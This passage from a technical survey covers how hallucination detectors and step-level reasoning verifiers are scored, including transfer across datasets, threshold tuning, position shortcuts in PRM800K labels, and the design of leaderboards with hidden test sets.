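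Two teams can get different scores for the same detector, even with the same language model and dataset. Tong and colleagues tested several of these methods with Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. Their score for semantic entropy, 0.708, is almost identical to the 0.709 in Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet. But they found 0.840 for SAPLMA where OpenHalDet has 0.917, and 0.726 for ICR Probe where OpenHalDet has 0.629. One difference is that Tong and colleagues had the model choose between two given answers, while Li and colleagues let it write its own.

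The choice of task affects scores more than any of this. With Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA's AUROC in OpenHalDet ranged from 61% on one set of programming problems to 93% on calls to software tools, even though it was trained separately on each dataset.

### Detectors that kept working

Bhatnagar and colleagues trained their version of DRIFT on one of four question-answering datasets and tested it on the others, with Qwen2.5-7B as the language model. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the probe used only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also used the answer. Within a single dataset, the ranges were 0.82 to 0.87 and 0.87 to 0.94, so switching datasets reduced performance fairly little. However, three of the four datasets consist of short factual questions that the model answers from memory, and GPT-4o labelled all the answers. The good results from the question alone also suggest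 that the probe is partly detecting hard questions, which may work across question-answering datasets but not on summaries.

*TriLens* (2026) presents a detector that reads off a model's next-word prediction at each layer and measures how uncertain it is. The paper compares it with two older probes, ICR Probe and SAPLMA, on four benchmarks, including TriviaQA, HaluEval and SQuAD. When the training and test benchmarks differed, TriLens's average AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.848, ICR Probe's from 0.825 to 0.738, and SAPLMA's from 0.778 to 0.678. TriLens stayed above 0.79 in all 12 pairings of different training and test benchmarks.

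Other tests of this kind went less well, and TriviaQA was one of the easier datasets to transfer to. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third. Neither the new probe nor a plain linear one transferred reliably, and the only clearly meaningful result came when TriviaQA was the third dataset. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that the datasets differ too much in answer format and type of error. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) found a similar pattern when it trained SAPLMA on three datasets and tested it on a fourth. SAPLMA's F1, averaged over correct and wrong answers, was 73.9% on TriviaQA but only 56.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

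The highest transfer scores come from Tong and colleagues, whose method looks for misleading keywords. In one of their examples, a question asks which musician was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. The right answer is Rod Stewart, but the model picks Eric Clapton, possibly because it links the record label more strongly with him. The detector works in three steps:

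1. It blanks out each two-word piece of the question in turn and measures how much the model's preference for its own answer over the alternative changes.
2. It deletes the most influential piece and repeats the measurements on what remains.
3. A simple classifier combines these changes with features of the hidden states.

Deleting the misleading phrase often leads the model to the right answer if its original answer was wrong, but tends to leave it without a clear answer if the original was right.

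The team trained this detector on ScientistQA, froze it, and tested it on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. In a second experiment, they trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Language model | ScientistQA | ScientistQA to new subjects | DROP, trained on DROP | TriviaQA to DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.910 | 0.931 | 0.919 | 0.709 |
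| Mistral-7B | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.968 | 0.852 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.705 |

Two cheaper versions of the detector, which test fewer pieces of each question, scored between 0.76 and 0.93 on the new subjects.

How the team selected the new questions helps explain these results. The team wrote the questions in ScientistQA's format, with one right and one wrong candidate, and kept only those for which a separate check showed that the language model knew the facts about both candidates. This excludes errors caused by missing knowledge and keeps the kind the method is designed to catch. Tong and colleagues suggest that this selection may be why some scores rose after the move. The test therefore covers new subjects, but not a new format or a new type of error. The move from TriviaQA to DROP also changes the format, and after that move the detector scored 12 to 21 points lower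 than one trained on DROP.

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, extended the evidence to long answers and to models with up to 405 billion parameters. Their probes need only one answer from the model and performed about as well as methods that compare many answers, with up to 100 times less computation. The probes also worked on text from models they hadn't trained on, when a smaller open model read the text and supplied the hidden states. This agrees with Rathmayr and colleagues' findings on RAGTruth. Success with large models alone wouldn't show transfer, because a probe can train on each model's own hidden states.

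### Why some detectors transfer and others don't

Several of these studies tested SAPLMA. It scored 0.552 when transferred from RAGTruth to SQuAD, 0.606 from ScientistQA to the new subjects, and an average of 0.678 across transfers between the four benchmarks in the TriLens paper. The method is nominally the same each time, so the differences must come from the data, the language models or the way each team ran it.

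Scores on new subjects also depend on the detection method. On the same 849 questions, SAPLMA scored 0.606 and the keyword detector scored 0.931. Keyword analysis accounts for only part of this lead, because the detector also uses the alternative answer. With Llama, a classifier that used the hidden states for both candidates, without blanking out any words, reached 0.854 on new subjects. Adding the keyword measurements raised the score by 4 points with Llama, 14 with Mistral and 20 with Qwen.

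TriLens and the keyword detector may succeed because their main inputs, uncertainty and changes in preference, mean the same thing in every dataset. Raw hidden states also encode the subject and format of a text, which a probe can wrongly treat as signs of error. But the DRIFT probe of Bhatnagar and colleagues uses raw hidden states and still transfers well between sets of factual questions, so raw hidden states seem good enough when the datasets are alike.

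The effect of hallucination type is harder to judge. Most of the successes involve wrong answers to factual questions, and the clearest failure involves claims that a source document doesn't support. The training data may explain that failure better than the type of error does, since TriLens transferred between SQuAD and benchmarks of factual recall without much loss. Errors that follow a plausible pattern are a better example of a type that is hard to detect, because the surname experiment varied only the strength of the pattern and kept the training procedure and detectors the same.

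None of these studies varies the data, the error type and the method one at a time. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's transfer table can't separate these factors either, because their probe scored poorly even on some of the datasets it was trained on. It would be more informative to train several detectors on a large document-based dataset, with equal error rates across its tasks, and test them on a second one labelled by different people using the same definition. If simple probes still scored near 0.5, the type of error would be the likely cause. If they did well, the earlier failure on SQuAD would be better explained by the use of RAGTruth as training data than by a weakness in hidden states.

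## Checking benchmarks for wrong reasoning steps

A detector of wrong reasoning steps shows one of the largest drops in score on unfamiliar data. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) report that it scored an AUROC of 99.8% on PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions with a label on each step. When they left PRM800K out of the training data, it scored 51.3%, barely better than chance. How to interpret these scores depends on what the step labels mark and whether a step's position in the solution reveals its label.

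### What a step label marks

A benchmark can ask a detector to judge every step or to find the first wrong one. The steps after a mistake are hard to judge. Suppose a solution arrives at $x=2$ when the right value is 3, and then does correct algebra with the 2. Whether those later steps count as wrong depends on how the benchmark defines an error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by asking only for the earliest error.

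In one of their items, the task is to find the whole number $n$ from 0 to 180 for which $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. A language model's solution starts from the fact that cosine repeats every 360° (step 0) and reduces 568° to 208° (step 1). Both steps are right, but step 2 uses the false identity $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ-\theta)$; the two sides have opposite signs. Step 2 is the first wrong step, so the label is 2. A solution without errors gets the label −1.

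Other datasets treat the steps after an error differently. PRM800K mostly leaves them unlabelled. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), annotators marked the first major mistake, and the researchers then labelled every later step incorrect. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, point out that a model can notice an earlier error and repair it. Their detector estimates the probability that each step breaks a valid line of reasoning and the probability that it repairs a broken one.

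Datasets also define errors differently. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026), which labels steps with the help of the proof-checking language Lean, marks the first step that lacks a justification. A detector that learns this stricter rule will flag some true but unjustified steps before the error labeled in ProcessBench, and those early flags will be scored as wrong. In one training run, the number of flags before the ProcessBench error rose from 158 after 532 updates to 379 after 1,332. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference but doesn't test this directly. It also labels at least one mathematically sound step as a misapplied theorem, because the Lean version named a library result in a form that the software didn't accept.

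### How ProcessBench scores a detector

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from four datasets, which range from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to Olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Three experts first read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts agreed, and discarded about 30%. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8%. Some labels may therefore be wrong, and the benchmark may lack the hardest cases.

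For each of the four parts, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_{\text{flawed}}\,A_{\text{correct}}}{A_{\text{flawed}}+A_{\text{correct}}}$$

$A_{\text{flawed}}$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the detector locates the error at exactly the right step. $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of correct solutions in which it flags no error. The formula is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, so this F1 differs from the one in earlier sections. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower accuracy, so a detector can't score well by rarely flagging anything. On OlympiadBench, the language model Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct flagged no error in 97.3% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 19.5% of the flawed ones. Its F1 is 32.5, while an ordinary average would be 58.4.

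Checking only the final answer can miss wrong steps. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with a correct final answer contain a wrong step, compared with 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

Many of the detectors in the ProcessBench tables are process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. The table below combines F1 scores (in per cent) from Zheng and colleagues with those from comparisons in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026).

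| Detector | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, a general model with a prompt | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | 73.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues' own model, fine-tuned on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
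| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

The specialised detectors score well below perfect, and the top entry dates from 2024. These comparisons don't include the strongest general models of late 2026, which could well do better than o1-mini.

Zhang and colleagues report that GPRM beats strong baselines by 5.4 points, which is its lead over a detector called R-PRM. Its lead over GenPRM-7B, in the same table, is only 1.5 points, which could be luck because the standard error of each average is roughly 0.9 points. The table also omits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a much larger model that scored 2.5 points higher.

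### Thresholds chosen on the benchmark itself

A detector that scores each step needs a threshold to identify the first wrong one. For two such detectors, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on ProcessBench's GSM8K part, which then counted for a quarter of the average. Nikulkov followed the same procedure and also used GSM8K to choose how to turn scores into verdicts. The options were the difference between a step's score and the previous step's score, that difference rescaled, and a ratio. This is a mild form of the test-set tuning described earlier.

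The GSM8K part has 207 flawed and 193 correct solutions, which gives its F1 a standard error of about 2.5 points. Neighbouring thresholds give mostly the same verdicts, so picking the threshold that happens to score best might add a point or two on GSM8K and up to about half a point to the average.

Choosing the threshold on one part of a benchmark can also lower a detector's score on the other parts. With a threshold chosen on GSM8K, Skywork-PRM-7B passed 82.9% of the correct solutions on GSM8K but only 31.9% of those on OlympiadBench, and its F1 fell from 70.8 to 22.9. OlympiadBench solutions are longer, so there are more steps where the detector can raise a false alarm. Some of the drop in F1 may come from the threshold rather than from a failure to rank the steps. AUROC would help to separate the two causes because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

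Nikulkov's detector averages 44.9, ahead of the best version of an earlier method, ImplicitPRM, at 43.2. The new detector trails on GSM8K, the part used for tuning (68.9 to 72.1), but leads on each of the other three, so its overall lead doesn't come from the tuning data. Without GSM8K, however, a variant of ImplicitPRM that works without a reference model comes out ahead, averaging 37.8 to the new detector's 36.9. If one part of a benchmark is set aside for choosing thresholds, the final score should exclude it.

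Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, tested detectors on VisualProcessBench, a benchmark of reasoning steps in problems with images. For each detector, they chose the threshold that maximised "the overall validation F1", but they describe no separate validation set. If they used the test items, all their scores are somewhat too high. The comparison between the new and standard methods would be less affected, because both had the same advantage. The two differ by at most 1.2 points overall, and the paper claims only that they perform about equally well.

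Gan and colleagues avoided the issue by scoring ProcessBench at a fixed threshold of 0.5, although this penalises a detector that ranks the steps well but gives generally high or low scores. Alvarez and Baheri followed the better practice of choosing their thresholds on a separate validation split and freezing them before testing. Threshold tuning therefore can't explain their 99.8%, and it wouldn't have raised AUROC anyway.

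### From 99.8% to 51.3%

Alvarez and Baheri's method has two parts, a teacher and a student. Both start from a language model's last-layer hidden states, averaged over the words of each step. The student is the detector that someone could use in practice. It is a recurrent neural network that reads the whole sequence of steps forwards and backwards, so its score for a step can depend on later steps. It is trained on the step labels and the teacher's scores.

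The table gives the student's results in per cent. "Familiar" means the training data included other items from the same dataset, and "left out" means the student trained only on the other three datasets.

| Test dataset | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, left out | First error found, familiar | First error found, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 99.8 | 51.3 | 92.9 | 9.7 |
| ProcessBench | 75.0 | 62.5 | 34.4 | 38.7 |
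| HaluEval | 88.4 | 58.3 | 78.6 | 59.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 96.5 | 51.4 | 96.8 | 50.4 |

The student's ProcessBench accuracy is low even on familiar data, at 34.4%. Alvarez and Baheri write that the student beats the baselines in-domain, but three baselines found the first error in ProcessBench solutions more often. The best of these, which uses only the uncertainty of the model's word predictions, scored 46.3%. About 34.7% of ProcessBench solutions contain no error, so if the accuracy figure includes them, a program that never flagged anything would do about as well as the student.

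The student also failed when Alvarez and Baheri moved it between language models. It scored about 94% when trained and tested on the same model, whether Qwen, Llama or Mistral, but between 33.4% and 58.5% on a model it hadn't trained on. Probes usually fail this way when moved between models. The collapse on a new dataset is more informative, because when PRM800K was left out of the training data, the student still trained on ProcessBench, which also consists of mathematical solutions.

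### Why the teacher's scores are not detection results

The teacher did much better across language models, with AUROCs between 90.1% and 91.7%. But it receives the correct step labels for each test solution before scoring it. Alvarez and Baheri say nobody could deploy it and present it as a diagnostic upper bound on the signal in the hidden states. They take its stable results as evidence that errors leave a geometric trace that transfers between models. The scores can't support that conclusion, because the teacher gets the correct labels for every new solution.

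The labels could produce a high score even if the hidden states contained no information about errors. The teacher averages the hidden states of the steps labelled correct and measures, among other things, how far each step lies from that average. The correct steps helped to set the average, so they tend to lie closer to it. Suppose the hidden states are pure noise, with variance $s^2$ in every dimension, and a solution has $n$ correct steps. The expected squared distance from the average, per dimension, is

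$$s^2\left(1-\frac1n\right)\ \text{for a correct step}, \qquad s^2\left(1+\frac1n\right)\ \text{for a wrong step}$$

With four correct steps, a wrong step's squared distance is on average 5/3 that of a correct step. In the teacher's 16 dimensions, ranking steps by this distance would give an AUROC of about 0.84 from noise alone.

The 0.84 figure doesn't estimate how much the labels helped, because real hidden states aren't pure noise and the teacher combines the distance with other features. The teacher scored only 59.2% on ProcessBench when that dataset was missing from its training data, which is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it transfers stably across datasets. A fair test would run the teacher on random vectors, or on real hidden states with shuffled labels, and report how far above 50% it scores.

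### Whether position gives the label away

PRM800K's labelling mostly stops at the first error, which may explain the 99.8%. Lightman and colleagues introduced this rule in the second of their two labelling phases. The second-phase solutions all end at the earliest wrong step, so Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 solutions in PRM800K's test data, all from the first phase, as usable for finding errors.

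If researchers keep only the labelled steps, nearly every wrong step is the last one in its solution. A program could then find errors without reading any mathematics, by flagging the last step and nothing else. Lightman and colleagues' published counts allow a rough estimate of its score. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions make 10.7 steps per solution. Some 14.2% of solutions end correctly, and the other 85.8% would each end in their one wrong step. The rule catches all the wrong steps. Its only false alarms are the last steps of the correct solutions, which make up about 1.4% of all correct steps. Its AUROC is therefore

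$$\tfrac12\,(1 + 1 - 0.014) \approx 0.993$$

The rule would also identify the right step in about 86% of solutions, compared with the student's 92.9%. The estimate treats all of PRM800K as second-phase data. It does not use Lightman and colleagues' figure of 74.1% correct steps in the second phase, which may exclude neutral steps. Taken literally, that figure would mean solutions had only three or four steps, and the rule would still score about 0.97.

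It is only a hypothesis that the student learned such a rule. Alvarez and Baheri don't make clear whether they cut the solutions at the last labelled step. The student could use the cue, because it processes the steps in both directions and can detect when nothing follows. The hypothesis would explain why the student scored so much lower on ProcessBench, where the solutions continue after the error.

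Two other results count against position as the whole explanation. A linear probe that looks at one step at a time scored 91.3% on PRM800K without information about where a solution ends, because the language model processes text from left to right and its hidden states at one step contain nothing about the next. The drop to 51.3% is also hard to explain by position. Late steps are wrong more often in ProcessBench too, under the labels that Alvarez and Baheri used, so a student that had learned this pattern should have kept some advantage on shortened PRM800K solutions.

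Later steps in ProcessBench solutions are more likely to be labelled wrong because Alvarez and Baheri count every step after the first error as wrong. If all solutions had eight steps, 65% contained an error, as in ProcessBench, and the first error was equally likely to fall on any step, ranking steps by their number alone would give an AUROC of 0.73. The student scored 0.75 and the linear probe 0.68. Real solutions vary in length, and many of the first errors in ProcessBench come early, so the true figure for position may differ.

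### A position-only baseline

A position-only baseline is a classifier that is given a step's position but not its content. It is the step-level counterpart of the text-only baselines described earlier. Its inputs should be the number of steps before the given step, the number after it, and the total.

The baseline needs to include each step's distance from the end of the solution. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that if every step has the same chance of being wrong, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. The third step is then as likely to be wrong as the thirtieth, provided that the solution gets that far without an error. In solutions cut at the first error, the distance from the end would nearly always reveal the label, but a baseline with only the step number would miss this because the number counted from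 the start would be useless for predicting the label.

The baseline should use the same training and test solutions as the detector, and the same validation split to choose its threshold. If the baseline scored about 99% on PRM800K, the student's 99.8% would be almost no evidence that the student can recognise errors. A baseline score near 50% would refute the position hypothesis.

A second test would show whether the trained detector uses the cue. Researchers could cut correct solutions short at a random step and run the detector on them. Every remaining step is correct, so a detector that keeps flagging the last one is reacting to the cut. They could also restore the missing steps and score the detector again on the labelled steps. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they trained GPRM. Because GPRM reads the steps that follow the one it judges, they first had a model complete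 the unfinished solutions in the part of the training data that came from PRM800K. Completing the solutions removes the simplest shortcut, but it can introduce a new one if the added text differs in style from the original.

### A probe against text and length

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran baselines of this kind in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They studied the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model Qwen3 on hard mathematics problems. Before evaluating their probes, they decided that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best baseline without hidden states by 0.05 AUROC.

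The first task was to predict whether a solution's final answer was correct. The probe scored 0.81 with both models. The best baseline was a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as sentence length, the position of the final answer and how often the model wrote that it was checking its work or backtracking. It scored 0.78 with the smaller model and 0.77 with the larger one. The probe's lead was too consistent to be luck, but it fell short of the margin with both models. A simpler linear classifier with the same features did worse, so using it as the baseline instead would have made the probe look better.

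The second task was to locate the step at which a solution fails. Subhnil and colleagues had the model continue the solution several times from points along the way and recorded how often it reached the right answer, instead of using human labels. The failing step is the point after which the success rate never rises above 10%. A sign error from which the model never recovers would be an example.

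Failing steps tend to come late. Their median position was 70% of the way through a solution with the smaller model and 75% with the larger one. The natural baseline is therefore a rule that looks only at length. For a solution of $L$ steps, it predicts

$$t = \text{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big)$$

where $f$ is a fraction fitted on other problems. With $f = 0.7$ and 41 steps, it picks step 28. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the failing one.

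With the smaller model, the team trained a probe to point to the failing step and compared it with the length rule on 2,289 solutions to problems the probe hadn't trained on. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. With the larger model, they tested a different probe, which estimates the chance of success at each step, and it did worse than the rule in all five runs. Only an average of five of the pointing probes beat the rule, and only under one of two ways of weighting the training data.

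These results don't show that hidden states lack the information. The labels are noisy because they are based on 4 to 16 continuations at each point, mostly at every second step. Nobody knows how high a perfect detector would score against them. For about half of the solutions, the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels are the more serious problem.

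Subhnil and colleagues also report a search that looks directly at the stored continuations and finds the failing step within two steps in 80.4% of cases. They keep this result separate from the probes' scores because the search, like Alvarez and Baheri's teacher, has access to the data that define the right answer.

A failing step differs from a first wrong step, since a reasoning model can recover from an early error, and a solution with a correct answer can contain an invalid step. Many of the first errors in ProcessBench are within the first few steps, while Subhnil and colleagues' failing steps mostly come late. A probe that does worse than the length rule on failing steps might therefore still do well on ProcessBench, though its score there would also need to be compared with a position baseline.

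### Signals that position doesn't explain

Some of Subhnil and colleagues' evidence does point to a real signal. With the larger model, the probe's estimated chance of a correct answer was lower at the failing step than at other steps in similar positions in the same solution. They found no such difference with the smaller model, but they had only about a tenth as many solutions to compare. Adding the probe's score to the eleven text features also improved predictions of whether the final answer was correct, so the probe picked up something those features missed.

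Training on PRM800K can also produce a detector that works on other benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on PRM800K's step labels, after removing every problem that also appears in ProcessBench. The model averaged 56.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 42.1 for the best of the five other process reward models they tested. It processes text from left to right, so it couldn't have learned to look for the end of a solution. Its scores fell as the problems got harder, from 68.2 on GSM8K to 44.3 on Omni-MATH. PRM800K's labels evidently contain transferable information about errors, regardless of what Alvarez and Baheri's student learned from them.

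GPRM has also been tested outside mathematics, on Agent Error Bench, where the task is to find the earliest wrong step in a record of an AI agent's work. The 14-billion-parameter version identified that step in 54% of cases without any training on such records, compared with 45% for AgentDebug, a method based on the larger general model GPT-4.1. GPRM's input is the whole record, including the steps after the error, so a baseline that guesses from the position of the steps alone would help show how much of GPRM's score comes from their content.

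## Running a leaderboard whose scores stay valid

Baselines and relabelling can expose faults in an existing benchmark. The organizer of a new leaderboard can prevent many of these faults and set up checks to catch the rest. The table gives an eight-step procedure.

| Step | Reason | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State which outputs the scores describe and what counts as one independent draw | A score applies only to outputs like those in the test set | Narrower claims | Rankings depend on how the items were chosen |
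| 2. Size the test set for the smallest lead that matters | Luck decides close rankings on small sets | Labelling | The leaders' possible ranks overlap widely |
| 3. Hide two test sets, one for feedback and one for final scores | Nobody can tune on the final set | More labelling | Final scores are well below feedback scores |
| 4. Release little and log every submission | Each score reveals something about the labels | Slower development | Teams with more submissions lose more on the final set |
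| 5. Include control baselines | They show how far shortcuts can go | Little | A control comes close to the best detector |
| 6. Set equal tuning budgets and rerun detectors from code | Badly tuned baselines exaggerate a new method's lead | Computing and staff time | Reruns don't match the submitted scores |
| 7. Collect fresh items by the same procedure, and plot old scores against new | The plot can reveal inflated scores | Repeated labelling | The controls' scores change sharply, so the procedure may have changed |
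| 8. Retire the set under rules written in advance | A worn-out set misleads its users | Breaks in the record | Papers keep reporting scores on the retired set |

### What the items stand for

An organizer should name the language models, the prompts and the rule for selecting outputs. The SHROOM shared tasks, a series of hallucination-detection competitions, show why the selection rule matters. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an edition on answers to questions about images. Its test items came from three sources: random model outputs, outputs selected with a language model's help to balance the labels better, and errors that people wrote on purpose. The rankings on human-written and selected items were similar, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while the correlations between human-written and random items ranged from 0.58 to 0.91.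 Chance explains part of the difference, since each source had only about 350 to 490 items per language. But random outputs are closest to what users see, so a ranking based on the other two sources could favour the wrong detector.

For *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, which covered 14 languages, Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) hand-picked outputs that seemed to contain hallucinations. This saves annotators' time, but false-positive rates measured on such a set may not apply to ordinary outputs.

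The unit of sampling is whatever the organizer draws independently. RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses come from six language models answering the same 450 prompts. If a prompt is confusing, several of the six may fail in the same way, so the responses carry less information than 2,700 independent ones. For an average, $n$ responses in groups of $m$ are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

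independent responses, where $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. If $\rho$ were 0.3, the 2,700 responses would be worth 1,080. The formula is only approximate for AUROC, but it shows why adding prompts usually helps more than adding models. All answers to one prompt should also go into the same test set.

### How many items to label

With 500 items, half of them hallucinated, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.010 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. Reducing the standard error to 0.0025 takes 16 times as many items, or about 8,000.

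If two detectors have similar scores on the same items and the errors in those scores have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the scores has the same standard error as each score. One detector's lead over the other then has to be about 2 points to stand out from chance on 500 items, 1 point on 2,000 and half a point on 8,000.

Labelling 8,000 items takes 2,000 hours if three people each spend five minutes on every item. An organizer who doesn't have that much labelling time can use 2,000 items and treat detectors within a point of each other as tied. The standard error depends most on the number of hallucinated items. If only 10% of the 8,000 were hallucinated, it would more than double, to 0.0054.

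The SHROOM tasks used smaller test sets, and their rankings were uncertain. The 2025 edition received 2,618 submissions, an average of 187 per language, while most languages had about 150 test items. Vázquez and colleagues generally found no evidence that differences in rank were statistically significant. The 2026 edition had about 1,200 items per language, but its rankings were still uncertain. When they resampled the English test items 25,000 times, the 95% interval for the leading team's rank ran from 1 to 10. They recommend publishing such intervals with every ranking.

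### Two hidden sets

According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), four competitions on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, used the same 100 hidden tasks to give participants feedback, and the organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls this kind of repeated reporting "a slow information leak". On a hallucination benchmark with 100 items and two possible labels per item, about 100 exact scores would be enough to reveal every label.

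The ARC organizers concluded that they needed one hidden set of tasks for feedback and another for final scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the second version of their benchmark, which has 120 tasks in each set.

The public and private sets should be equally difficult, or a gap between their scores will be hard to interpret. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that scores dropped by 10–20% from ARC's public tasks to its private ones, though only 13 of the 66 papers it covers reported both scores. The drop may be due to overfitting, but it may also be due to a difference in difficulty, because *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) notes that the public evaluation tasks in ARC's first version were generally easier. An organizer can avoid this problem by collecting all the items first and then splitting them at random.

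A separate final set also keeps good methods from being overlooked. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a Kaggle competitor lists the scores of several models on the public and private parts of a contest. The model with the best public score, 0.856, had one of the lowest private scores, 0.832. The model with the best private score, 0.860, had a middling public score. This is a single case, and some of the reversal could be noise.

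The first SHROOM task, *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024), was stricter. It allowed each user 50 submissions but showed no scores until the contest was over, so nobody could adapt to the test set. Luck could still help a team that submitted many versions, because each team was ranked by its best one. If the 3,000 test items were divided evenly between the contest's two tracks, the best of 50 unrelated entries, all with a true accuracy of 80%, could score up to 2.9 points above that. Organizers can prevent this by having each team name one final entry before the scores come out.

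Hiding all scores makes mistakes harder to catch, and 144 of the 512 submissions in 2024 failed. The 2026 organizers provided a format checker, which lets teams find some of these mistakes without learning anything about the labels.

### What to release and what to record

During development, teams should see only one score from the feedback set, and only when it clearly improves on the best so far, as in Blum and Hardt's Ladder. The log should record the team, date, code version and everything the organizer sent back. Vázquez and colleagues withheld the test labels for their 2026 task but offered diagnostic analyses on request. The log should include such analyses too, because they also reveal information about the test set.

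*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) lists unlimited runs by developers among the ways a benchmark can fail. Organizers who log each team's submissions can limit them and later check whether the limit was low enough. After opening the final set, they can plot how much each team's score dropped on it against the team's number of submissions. Larger drops for teams that submitted more often suggest overfitting.

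Hidden items can also leak through the detectors. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that testing a model through its owner's online interface shows the owner the test prompts in plain text. A detector that sends each answer to a commercial language model exposes the items in the same way. The ARC organizers call their feedback tasks "semi-private" because commercial services have received them. The safest rule is to use only the organizer's own machines when running detectors on the final set. This excludes detectors that depend on commercial models, so an organizer who wants to include them should run them last and then treat the set as exposed.

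### Controls, budgets and reruns

Every results table should include the text-only, length-only and question-only controls described earlier, but even simpler controls can be informative. In the 2024 SHROOM task, labelling every output as correct was 59.3% accurate on one track and 63.3% on the other, while the organizers' baseline, a prompted language model, scored 69.7% and 74.5%. The 2025 organizers included a control that marked all text as hallucinated. It agreed with the annotators' marks better than the trained baseline did, partly because the organizers had chosen outputs likely to contain hallucinations.

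An equal tuning budget could mean trying 50 configurations of every method, including the baselines, and choosing the best one on separate validation data. The organizer then runs each detector from its code. Li and colleagues released a shared codebase with OpenHalDet that covers every stage from prompts to scores, and they measured how long each detector takes. A shared codebase removes accidental differences between tests, but a mistake in it can affect many results, so each method's original developers should check its rerun results before the organizer publishes them.

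Rerunning the code can confirm a score but doesn't show how many versions the team tried first. The organizer can ask for this number in a standard form. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) proposes that leaderboards accept such a form with each score and show beside it which details the team disclosed. This costs little because the organizer doesn't have to run a model. The paper notes, though, that a team can disclose every detail of an experiment and still have designed it badly.

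### Plotting old scores against new

The organizer runs the same detectors, without retraining them, on the old test set and on fresh items. The plot shows each detector as a point, with its old AUROC on the horizontal axis and its new AUROC on the vertical axis. A detector on the diagonal scored the same on both sets.

The table gives invented scores for two controls and eight detectors, A to H, in order of publication. Both test sets have 8,000 balanced items.

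| Detector | Old set | Fresh set, uniform drop | Fresh set, newest methods drop | Fresh set, all but the controls collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-only control | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Text-only control | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| A (oldest) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| D | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
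| F | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| G | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| H (newest) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

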